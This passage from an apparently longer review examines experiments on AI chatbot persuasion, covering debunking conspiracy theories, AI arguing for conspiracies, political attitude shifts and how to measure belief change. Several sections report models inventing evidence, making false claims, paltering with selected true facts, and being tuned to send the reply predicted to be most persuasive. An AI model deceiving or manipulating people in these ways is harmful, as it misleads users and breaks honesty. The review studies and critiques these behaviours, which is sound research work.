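| The rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | −13.3 |
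| Participants rate the sentence before they set out their evidence in detail | −10.3 |
| The AI has to persuade without facts or arguments | −3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the original. In that version, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it could not give them reasons. The study was too small to reliably detect gaps of less than about 6 or 7 points, so it cannot rule out moderate differences between the other versions. Without facts, the AI also told many more stories and talked more about the harm that conspiracy theories do. The comparison therefore shows that these were a poor substitute for evidence, but it does not show the effect of removing evidence without replacing it.

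Study 2 used a newer model, GPT-5.2, with 903 believers. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons, and by 1.4 after a control conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. After subtracting the control group's drop, the single message had about 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect (plausible range 58 to 101 per cent). Back-and-forth conversation may add something, but most of the drop occurs without it. Both studies suggest that people lower their ratings mainly because they read relevant evidence against the theory.

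In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that ratings before and after a conversation miss how people interpret the chatbot. They used the published transcripts of the 2024 experiments to examine why some participants resisted the chatbot, which became known as DebunkBot. Some dismissed it as they might dismiss a naive person. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. Others may accept a weak argument because they assume that an AI has access to all knowledge. Wardle and colleagues warn that researchers may then credit the arguments with an effect that depends on what people think of the source.

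The experiments support this in part. When Costello and colleagues pooled data from three experiments, the persuasive effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, but it was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was well below average. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues work even when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being recognised as AI. Deference to a machine therefore cannot explain most of the average effect.

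Transcripts matter more for individuals, because a baseline rating does not record what someone thinks of the chatbot. The effect may also depend on how much the theory matters to a person. In the 2024 experiments, it was only 5.8 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, although Study 2 of *Just the Facts* found no clear difference of this kind. Wardle and colleagues worry that a conversation may strengthen belief in people who resist it, which a fall in the average could hide.

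### What one sentence leaves out

Participants rated a one-sentence summary of their theory that the AI had written. The researchers asked them whether the summary was accurate, and in the first 2024 experiment excluded the 3.6 per cent whose theory the AI had summarised wrongly. But an accurate summary can still combine several beliefs that a person holds with different levels of confidence.

Suppose a man believes that an airline hid the cause of a crash, and that a minister helped because he owned shares in the airline. The model summarizes this as "An airline and a minister who owned its shares hid the cause of a crash." The man is 90% confident that the airline hid the cause, and 90% confident that, if it did, a minister who owned its shares helped. His confidence in the whole summary should be 90% × 90% = 81%. The chatbot then casts doubt on whether the minister owned any shares, and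 the second figure falls to 60%. His confidence in the summary is now 90% × 60% = 54%. If he uses the slider as a probability scale, his rating drops by 27 points, although he is still 90% confident that the airline hid the cause.

*Just the Facts* tested whether people were only conceding that the evidence they had cited was wrong. When the condensed sentence left that evidence out, belief fell by at least as much as before. In Study 1 of the 2024 experiments, participants also rated a fixed list of 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Among the 303 people whose own theory closely matched one on the list, belief in the listed version fell by 12.0 points more after the dialogue than after the control conversation, so the effect does not depend on a model having written the sentence. Neither result shows which parts of a theory people gave up, or whether they kept a weaker version, such as a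 suspicion that officials are still hiding something.

### Arguing for a conspiracy

If people respond to evidence, they may also respond to false evidence, since they can check little of it during a short conversation. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. A later revision, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), added a fourth experiment with 1,272 people.

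Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave it a baseline rating between 25 and 75. The AI then argued for or against the theory. Except in the third experiment, its instructions allowed it to make up evidence for either side. There was no control group, because earlier experiments had found that unrelated conversations hardly change these ratings. Without one, the figures are belief shifts rather than persuasive effects. In a few cases the condensed sentence stated the official account instead of the conspiracy theory, and the researchers reversed those ratings.

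| Model | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Study 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Study 3: standard GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Study 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Study 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Study 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

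In the first two experiments, the difference in size between the rise and the fall in belief was too small to distinguish from chance. The instruction to be accurate cut the rise by about two-thirds and left the fall almost unchanged. The rise shrank partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those. When it did argue for the theory with accurate claims, it still had 64 per cent of the effect that standard GPT-4o had in Study 2. The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people it was told to persuade that the theory was true.

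After the AI argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 in Study 2, to 5.8 and 3.2 points below baseline. Because everyone received this correction before leaving, the experiments cannot show whether the increases in belief would have lasted two months, as the decreases did in 2024.

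Arguing for and against a theory also had different effects on what people said they would post online. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for a theory, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, which was not statistically significant. Equal shifts in belief ratings therefore do not mean that people's willingness to express those beliefs in public shifts equally. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe.

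### Why the size of a shift cannot mark manipulation

A regulator might classify a conversation as manipulative if it moves a belief by more than a fixed number of points. With a threshold of 10, the average participant in Study 1 would count as manipulated whether the AI had argued for a false theory or against it. A higher threshold makes the problem worse. When the AI argued against the theory, 16 per cent of participants moved at least 40 points towards the AI's position, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. A 40-point threshold would classify corrections as manipulation more often than attempts to mislead. The opinion-shift indicator in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* has this problem.

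In Study 1, the AI could make up evidence whichever way it argued, so a defender of the threshold might reply that both sides were manipulative. An automated fact-checker rated 11.8 per cent of its claims against the theories as false, and 26.5 per cent of its claims for them. Comparing Study 3 with Study 2 avoids this problem. In Study 3, the AI had to be accurate when it argued against a theory. Only 4 per cent of its claims were false, and belief fell by 11.0 points. In Study 2, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points, and 22.8 per cent of its claims were false. The two groups were recruited separately, but the shifts were nearly the same size even though the conversations differed greatly in honesty.

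Participants' ratings of the conversation do not solve the problem either. In Study 1, they rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8), said it gave them more new information, and found it about equally unbiased. All of them had picked a theory they found partly plausible, so an AI that argued for it was also agreeing with them.

The size of a shift in belief cannot establish manipulation by itself. It may still matter once someone has established manipulation on other grounds, because a large shift towards a false belief will usually do more harm than a small one.

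### Accuracy as a benchmark

The obvious reply is to look at direction as well as size. If a true statement has the value 100 and a false one 0, a conversation's effect on accuracy is

accuracy gain = distance from the truth before − distance from the truth after.

If a participant starts at 55 on a false theory, the average shifts in Study 1 give 55 − 42.9 = 12.1 when the AI argues against the theory and 55 − 68.6 = −13.6 when it argues for it. The sign distinguishes the two groups, which the size of the shift alone could not do. The measure also suits most of the theories in these experiments, since the fact-checker rated 91 per cent of them as false and 2 per cent as true.

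People can reach a true conclusion by bad means. Suppose a woman is unsure whether the moon landing was a hoax, and a chatbot invents a confession by the man who started the rumour. Her rating of the hoax theory falls from 55 to 20, an accuracy gain of 35 points, but the chatbot has tricked her, and her new view depends on the fake confession. Kenton and colleagues could call her belief in the confession a faulty mental state. These experiments would not detect it, because they measure the accuracy of one belief at a time. A researcher would also have to ask her about the confession.

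Conversely, someone who honestly reports the best evidence available may lead a listener to a false conclusion because the evidence is misleading. By the accuracy measure, this would look the same as deception. For example, a witness whose honest but mistaken testimony leads a jury to convict an innocent man has misinformed the jury without manipulating it.

Checking the accuracy of each statement, instead of the conclusion, would catch the invented confession but miss paltering, in which an AI selects true facts and leaves out their context. In Study 2, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.5 points. As Costello and colleagues point out, we may learn little about whether a conclusion is true by checking the individual claims that support it.

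For recent events, the truth may not be known yet. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 believers soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with a chatbot lowered their confidence by about 7 points relative to a control group. When few facts were available, the chatbot spent more of the conversation warning people not to jump to conclusions. A rating of 90 would have been too high at that stage even if the theory had later turned out to be true. Ratings should therefore be compared with what the evidence supported at the time, though that evidence can favor a false theory or count against a true one.

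The corrections suggest another test, whether a belief survives once the person learns how the AI produced it. In the fourth experiment, all participants received a correction, including those whose AI had argued against the theory. It reversed the effect of arguments for a theory, but the effect of arguments against it remained. If the woman who believed the invented confession went back to 55 after learning that it was fake, that would show her new view had rested on the trick. But if other evidence kept her at 20, the chatbot would pass the test despite having lied to her. The test also requires someone to know which claims were false, and the correction is itself a persuasive conversation. People who ended up below their baselines may have been reacting to learning that an AI had deceived them, as well as to the evidence it had misrepresented.

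## Policy attitudes: average shifts, individual noise and decay

Few policy questions have a right answer, unlike questions about most conspiracy theories, so researchers can usually judge a change in someone's support only against the control group. The largest experiments on policy attitudes took place in the UK between December 2024 and September 2026. Their estimates of average effects are precise, but those effects mostly fade within months, and an average is a poor guide to any one participant's change.

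### Nineteen models and 707 policies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade British adults to support one of 707 policy positions. Its three studies collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, such as cats or office work.

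Each rating is the average of three answers on a scale from 0 to 100. One policy was to cut the UK's carbon emissions to net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing became more expensive. Participants said how strongly they supported it, how far they agreed that it would be a bad idea (the researchers reverse this score before averaging), and how far they agreed that it would have good consequences. The first two answers record an attitude, while the third is closer to a belief about what the policy would do. If a chatbot convinces someone that net zero would prevent deaths from air pollution, she might raise her third answer from 40 to 70 and leave the other two unchanged. Her rating would then rise by 10 points even though her support for the policy had not changed.

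The persuasive effect ranged from 1.2 points for the smallest model to 11.8 for a version of GPT-4o from March 2025. An earlier version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, had an effect of 8.6, so the later stages of training can matter more than size. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added only 0.4.

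In one training method, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open-source models but made no detectable difference to three OpenAI models in the same study. Under Klenk's definition, the method would be manipulative in both cases, but measuring only persuasive effects would not have revealed the manipulation in the OpenAI models.

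Hackenburg and colleagues also found that more persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

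One month after the first study, participants who had talked to GPT-4o or read a 200-word message from it rated the policies again. The supplement to the later manuscript of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* gives the effects at both times.

| Form of persuasion | Effect straight away | Effect one month later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about one of ten policies | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
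| Conversation about one of a wider set of policies | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| 200-word message | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

When compared directly, the conversation shifted attitudes 2.9 points more than the written message at first, but only about 0.1 points more a month later, so whether conversation appears more persuasive depends on when attitudes are measured. By contrast, the reduction in belief in conspiracy theories in the 2024 experiments did not fade significantly over two months. Those experiments differed in topic, country and procedure, so it is unclear which difference made the change last.

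### Expert persuaders and a follow-up after ten months

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI models with people who had experience or training in persuasion. A later revision added a follow-up survey. In the paper's three studies of attitudes, participants rated one of ten UK policies, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. They did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

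| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead seems to come from the volume of its claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things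 up, so asking people whether they were deceived is a poor way to detect deception.

In September 2026, the researchers invited all 4,055 people from the three attitude studies to rate their policies again, and 2,782 did. The median delay was ten months overall, but five for the third study. Among those who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9).

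The share retained is the later effect divided by the immediate one:

AI: 1.9 / 12.9 = 14.7%

human persuaders: 0.4 / 7.3 = 5.5%

Hackenburg and colleagues give 14 per cent for AI and 5 per cent for humans, presumably from unrounded figures. These shares are much less certain than they look. Dividing the ends of each range by the immediate effect gives 3 to 26 per cent for AI and −15 to 26 per cent for humans, so the share of the effect that lasted may have been no larger for AI than for humans. In points, AI's remaining effect was still larger by 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4).

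### Why two time points cannot fix a decay curve

An effect of 12.9 points at the start and 1.9 after ten months could have faded in many ways. If it loses the same proportion every month, it follows

effect after t months = 12.9 × e^(−kt), with k = ln(12.9 / 1.9) / 10 = 0.19,

and it halves about every 3.6 months. But a straight line also passes through both points, as does a curve that falls fast and then levels off. The table shows four curves that agree exactly with the two measurements.

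| Shape of the decline | After 1 month | After 10 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of points lost each month, until nothing is left | 11.8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| The same proportion lost each month | 10.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Fast at first, then slower: 12.9 / (1 + t)^0.8 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| A drop within days to a lasting remainder | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Once the starting effect is known, each of these curves has one number left to set, and a single later measurement can always set it. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence for any of them. If an election took place three weeks after the conversations, the effect on polling day could be anywhere from 2 to 12 points.

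The effect may fade quickly at first. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after one month. In the 2026 experiments, 83 per cent would have remained at that point if the effect had shrunk at a constant proportional rate. But the two sets of experiments used different models and partly different policies, so their results cannot be plotted on one curve. The ten-month figure also combines people who answered after about five months with people who answered after about ten. To trace the curve, researchers would need to randomly assign participants in one experiment to several follow-up dates.

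People may have forgotten the arguments, heard better ones on the other side, or never have been fully convinced, and the decline does not show which. Rapid fading also does not show that an influence was manipulative, because people forget most of a good lecture within months and can remember a frightening lie for years.

### An average effect is not one person's state

Suppose a man's support for a policy rises by 12.9 points after a conversation with an AI, and this matches the AI's average effect. The AI may still have moved him by a different amount, because ratings also change without any persuasion.

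Imagine that ratings in the control group change by a random amount, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 15 points. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) If the changes follow a bell curve, the share of people who rise by 12.9 or more is the area beyond

12.9 / 15 = 0.86 standard deviations,

which is 0.195. About one control participant in five would show the same rise as the man, with no persuasion at all.

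If persuasion raised every rating in another group by exactly 12.9 points, on top of the same random changes, half of that group would rise by at least 12.9 points, and one in five would still end up below their baseline. With 1,000 people in each group, 500 persuaded people and 195 control participants would rise by at least 12.9 points, so 28 per cent of the people with such a rise would be control participants.

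The average is nevertheless very precise, because random changes largely cancel out across many people. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the difference between two such groups, is

15 × √(2 / 1,000) = 0.67 points.

The persuasive effect is 19 times larger than this. A regulator could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a chatbot had changed its users' attitudes on average and still be unable to tell whether it had changed a particular user's attitude.

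The figure of 15 is an assumption, but the 2025 experiments suggest it is realistic. When researchers compare two equal halves of a sample, the standard error is roughly twice the spread divided by the square root of the sample size. Hackenburg and colleagues report a standard error of 0.22 for about 19,300 people in the second study, which implies a spread of about 15 points around the rating predicted from the baseline. All these people had talked to a persuasive model, so part of the spread may come from real differences in how they responded. If the spread in a control group were only 10 points, one person in ten would rise by 12.9 points or more.

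Very large shifts are more informative. With a spread of 15 points, only about one control participant in 740 would rise by 45 or more, so a rise of that size is hard to explain by chance. Small shifts provide almost no evidence about one person. About 45 per cent of the control group would rise by at least 1.9 points, the average that remained at the long follow-up. The real spread is probably wider after ten months of news and ordinary life.

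### Errors in self-ratings

Self-ratings have several problems, including random fluctuation. A control group removes some of these problems from the average but does not correct any individual's score.

| Source of error | Does a control group remove it from the average? | What remains for the individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | Yes, except for chance differences that shrink in larger groups | All of it |
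| Regression to the mean | Yes, if the same rule selects both groups | All of it, especially after an extreme first rating |
| Ceilings and floors | No | Any change beyond 0 or 100 is invisible |
| Unequal steps on the scale | No | A shift of 10 points has no fixed meaning |
| Answers that please the researcher | Only if both groups feel the same pressure | An unknown part of the shift |
| Consistency with the first answer | No | The rating may understate the change |
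| Selective dropout | Only if it affects both groups alike | People who leave have no later rating |

People give different answers to the same survey question at different times, and political scientists disagree about why. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued that most people have no settled attitude on most issues. They hold a mix of considerations and answer based on whichever come to mind. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, replied that much of the instability comes from relying on single questions. When they averaged answers to many questions about one area of policy, they found stable preferences.

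The dispute matters for any definition that compares a person's attitude with her earlier one. If Ansolabehere and colleagues are right, she has an underlying attitude to measure, and researchers need better instruments. If Zaller and Feldman are right, a chatbot that brings up the cost of fuel may change her rating by changing what she is thinking about, without replacing any earlier view. Averaging three answers, as both sets of experiments do, reduces random error, but less than averaging many would.

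**Regression to the mean.** Extreme ratings are more likely than moderate ones to contain a large error, so they tend to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose people's attitudes average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and each rating adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. The share of the variation in ratings that reflects real attitudes is

20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8.

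Even without a change of mind, someone whose first rating is 80 then has an expected second rating of 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74, and someone whose first rating is 20 has an expected second rating of 26.

In the second study of the 2025 experiments, the best-fitting line for people who talked to an open-source model without extra persuasion training was

later rating = 19.6 + 0.79 × baseline.

By this line, a person who starts at 20 rises by about 15 points and one who starts at 80 rises by about 3. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, so it does not show that opponents are five times as easy to persuade. Estimating how much is due to regression requires control participants with the same baselines.

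The same caution applies to counts of people who switched sides. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various human persuaders. Some of the 48 per cent would have crossed the midpoint anyway because of regression to the mean. But regression to the mean affects all these groups, so it cannot easily explain the gap between them.

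A person who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by no more than 5 points, however strong the argument. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with fairly low baselines and 3.7 among those with fairly high ones. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who already agreed may have had less room to move. Subtracting the control group's change does not correct for this, because the ceiling hides changes that persuasion would have caused.

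Even away from the ends of the scale, moves of the same number of points may not be equal changes in attitude. Suppose one group moves from 50 to 60 and another from 88 to 95. The first group moved further in points, 10 against 7. But a researcher who thinks each point counts for more near the ends might use the natural logarithm of rating / (100 − rating), which gives a move of 0.41 for the first group and 0.95 for the second. A researcher can't tell from the answers alone which scale is right. Behaviour is one possible guide, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation across its conditions between effects on attitudes and effects on actions such as signing petitions.

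After ten minutes of hearing the case for a policy, participants can guess what the experiment is about and may raise their ratings to please the researcher. People who chatted about cats have no such cue, so subtracting their ratings doesn't remove this bias. Comparing AI with human persuaders works better, because both groups have heard arguments for the policy.

Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how far people adjust their answers in this way. They repeated several published experiments and told randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the size of the effects, and even paying people to give the expected answers did not reliably do so. Their results make it unlikely that politeness explains most of a 12.9-point effect, although a partner who argues back may create more social pressure than a written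 survey.

Hackenburg and colleagues add that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants trying to please researchers. That argument applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 points may have been real changes that faded, or may have included some politeness from the start, so the case for the immediate effect depends more on evidence like Mummolo and Peterson's.

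**Selective dropout.** In the 2026 experiments, 3.5 to 5 per cent of participants left after meeting their partner but before giving a second rating. In the first two studies, fewer left the AI and control groups than the groups with human partners. To check whether this difference explained the AI's lead, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, and the AI still came out ahead. These bounds are worst-case estimates that discard the highest or lowest ratings from the group that kept more people, until both groups have lost the same share.

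The long follow-up lost far more people, about 31 per cent. Return rates were similar for people who had talked to AI and to humans, and the AI's lead remained after similar checks. But similar return rates do not guarantee that the same kinds of people came back from each group. If the conversation had no lasting effect on anyone who was missing, and every group lost the same share, the AI's average effect among all the original participants would be 1.9 × 2,782 / 4,055, or about 1.3 points. It would be lower if the missing people had turned against the policy because the AI annoyed them.

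### The case for asking twice

Some of these errors arise because researchers ask for a rating before the conversation. They could avoid those errors by asking only afterwards and comparing the groups. Many political scientists used to prefer that design because they worried that a first question would draw attention to the topic, reveal the purpose of the study, or tempt people to repeat their first answer.

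Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared repeated measurement with asking only afterwards in six studies. The two designs tended to give the same results, but repeated measurement was much more precise because it removes differences that existed before the experiment. If the correlation between first and second ratings is r, a study that adjusts for the baseline needs only about 1 − r² times as many people. If r is 0.8, that is 36 per cent as many. Clifford and colleagues calculated that an effect that would take about 1,000 people to detect with a single rating takes only 200 to 600 with two.

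Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the test with 13,163 Americans and did find a bias. Effects were consistently a little smaller when people had answered the question before. They still recommend asking twice in most cases, even in very short surveys, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the small bias. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gain assumes the number of participants stays the same, so it holds only if the extra questions don't drive people away.

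A wish to be consistent would produce a small bias of this kind. In the 2025 experiments, participants saw their first rating again before the conversation and had to explain it in writing, which could strengthen that wish. If it made everyone move only 90 per cent as far as they otherwise would, a true effect of 14.3 points would appear as 12.9. The control group could not correct this, because its members had no change to understate. Asking for a rating after every message could add to the pressure to be consistent.

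This defence of repeated measurement shows that, on average, a first rating does little harm to the estimated effect, but not that the difference between two ratings accurately records one person's change. One of Clifford and colleagues' experiments, with 965 students, gives a reason to doubt that it does. As Jordan and colleagues describe it, many students whose answers had changed reported that their opinions had not. Jordan and colleagues treat these reports as mistaken, but the students were right if their answers had changed only through random error, and two ratings are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

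Researchers could reduce the random error by asking each person several times. In the earlier example, each rating had an error with a standard deviation of 10, so the difference between two ratings has an error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. Averaging four ratings before the conversation and four after it would halve this to about 7. The share of unpersuaded people whose ratings rise by 12.9 points or more would then drop from about 18 per cent to about 3 per cent. This works only if people answer afresh each time instead of repeating remembered answers, and if repeated questioning doesn't change their minds.

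## Ratings after every message and of related beliefs

Ratings before and after a conversation show how much a person's opinion changed, but not when it changed or which of her reasons changed. Some researchers therefore ask for a rating after every message, and others also ask about the beliefs behind the opinion. Both methods record more about what a person believes, though the extra questions may influence her answers.

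### A rating after each message

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, introduced a platform for such experiments called PersuasionTrace. A participant rates from 0 to 100 how much she agrees with a statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid." OpenAI's GPT-5 then tries to change her mind, with permission to lie. She answers the same question after each of its messages and once more at the end. Most conversations have four turns, which gives a trajectory of six ratings:

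(b_pre, b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄, b_post)

GPT-5 argues for the statement if the baseline is 50 or lower and against it otherwise. To compare people whom it pushed in opposite directions, Moore and colleagues calculate

persuader-relative change = (b_post − b_pre) × s,

where s is 1 if GPT-5 argued for the statement and −1 if it argued against. A woman who moves from 40 to 55 scores +15, and so does a man who moves from 70 to 55.

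Because GPT-5 always argues against the side a person starts on, the formula counts regression to the mean as persuasion. A control group would correct the average, but only 9 of the study's 255 conversations were controls. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average change across those nine conversations has a standard error of 5 points.

The other 246 participants fall into four groups. The largest group, of 106 people, discussed a decision in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job, over two to ten turns. Another 84 also rated related beliefs, 32 had the standard text conversation, and 24 could speak to GPT-5 aloud. Moore and colleagues compared the personal, standard and spoken groups with the controls, and ratings moved significantly further in all three.

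### People who moved and people who did not

The trajectory analysis uses the 84 people who rated related beliefs, all of whom discussed the statement about social media. The k-means algorithm grouped them by trajectory into two clusters. In one cluster, 44 people barely moved, with an average persuader-relative change of 0.039. The other 40 moved by an average of 0.437. These figures appear to be fractions of the scale, so they correspond to about 4 and 44 points. People in the second cluster moved mostly at the start, then moved partway back and settled.

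K-means produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, whether or not the data contain separate groups, so these clusters don't show that some people are persuadable and others are not. If changes were spread evenly between 0 and 50 points, a request for two clusters would split them at 25, giving averages of 12.5 and 37.5. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that overall movement largely determines their clusters, and that it would take more data to establish subtler differences in the paths.

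Starting points may also explain part of the split. People with higher baselines were more likely to be in the cluster that moved a lot. At least 54 of the 84 started at 65 or above, so GPT-5 argued against the statement in their conversations. Someone who starts at 95 has more room to fall than someone who starts at 55, and her rating also tends to fall more because of regression to the mean.

A trajectory shows when a person's ratings shifted, but it doesn't necessarily show which message caused the shift, because GPT-5 adapts to what people say. The cluster that moved a lot had received more emotional appeals. Those appeals may have persuaded them, or GPT-5 may have used more of them with people who were already changing their minds. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly choosing the style of each message.

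### Equal endpoints, different paths

Suppose Anna and Beth both talk to a chatbot that argues for a congestion charge.

| | Baseline | After message 1 | After message 2 | After message 3 | After message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 55 |
| Beth | 40 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 |

Both have a belief shift of 15 points, but Anna has been slowly warming to the charge, while Beth was impressed by the first message and has been having doubts ever since. If the chatbot invented a statistic in that message, Beth may have believed it at first and then begun to suspect it, while Anna may never have given it much weight.

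A model that predicts the next rating from the present one must make the same forecast for Anna and Beth, who are both at 55, if they receive the same next message. Such a model assumes the Markov property, which means that once we know the present state, the past adds nothing to the prediction. But if each woman's rating keeps moving in the direction it has been going, Anna's next rating will be about 58 and Beth's about 50. The present rating would then be an incomplete description of each woman's state, like the height of a ball without its velocity.

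A researcher could test this by checking whether the previous rating improves the forecast:

next rating = a + b × present rating + c × previous rating.

If c is not zero, the present rating alone is not enough to predict the next one. Momentum can produce a nonzero c, but so can random error. Suppose neither woman's opinion is changing, and her last two ratings are equally noisy readings of it. The best simple guess for her next rating is then the average of those two, which is 53.5 for Anna and 57.5 for Beth. Here c is positive, because a high previous rating suggests a higher opinion. With momentum, c is negative, because a high previous rating means the person's rating has been falling. The two effects can cancel out, so even a c of zero would not prove that one rating is enough.

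### Four conversations in four weeks

Paths can also extend over weeks. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analysed conversations that 770 Italian adults had with language models once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed one topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) with one of four models, for ten rounds a week. The researchers treat persuasion as a process with several dimensions, and after each conversation participants rated, among other things, the strength of their initial arguments, how far the conversation had altered their views, and how human the model seemed.

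These ratings did not move together. People who started out highly convinced of their initial arguments rarely became much less convinced, but reports of opinion change varied more. Carrillo and colleagues interpret those reports as a feeling of having been influenced, not as a direct measure of lasting change. Someone can find a chatbot's case impressive and still keep her view. Moore and colleagues add that direct questions about change are open to response substitution, in which people answer a different question from the one asked. A participant might report a large change to show that she liked the conversation.

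The study provides weaker evidence about persuasion than its title suggests. Everyone talked to a model about their topic, so there was no control group, and the first rating came after the first conversation. If that conversation changed people's minds and the next three did not, their convictions would look stable. People who trust AI reported more opinion change, but this may also reflect how they answer such questions.

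In the statistical models, ratings depended heavily on the person giving them. Participants' known traits, the topic and features of the conversation explained 17 per cent of the variation in reported opinion change. Adding a constant for each participant, which raises or lowers all of that person's answers, increased this to 55 per cent. For conviction, the figure rose from 11 to 44 per cent. The constant might reflect a lasting disposition or a habit of using one end of the slider.

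Carrillo and colleagues also sorted the ratings into five ranges and counted how often people moved between them from week to week. People stayed in the same range more often than if their later answers had been shuffled. This shows that answers persist, but not that last week's answer is enough on its own to predict this week's.

### What a belief state might contain

Moore and colleagues propose a richer state, a Bayesian network, and use it to build a simulated participant. The network is a set of statements joined by arrows, and the probability of each statement depends on the statements that point to it. The main statement is the claim on the slider, and the others are beliefs that count for or against it. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, one such belief is that algorithmic feeds shorten attention spans.

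Take a network with only one supporting belief. A woman gives a probability of 0.5 to the statement that a congestion charge would cut traffic. She would give 0.8 to the main claim, that the charge would be good for the city, if she were sure that it cut traffic, and 0.2 if she were sure that it did not. Her credence in the main claim is therefore

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

When a message supports a belief, the simulation updates it by the rule

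new odds = old odds × (1 + f × u),

where f reflects how relevant and how rhetorically forceful the argument is for this listener, and u is its direction, up to a maximum of 1. If f is 0.5 and u is 0.8, the odds that the charge cuts traffic rise from 1 to 1.4, which is a probability of 0.583. The main claim becomes

0.583 × 0.8 + 0.417 × 0.2 = 0.55.

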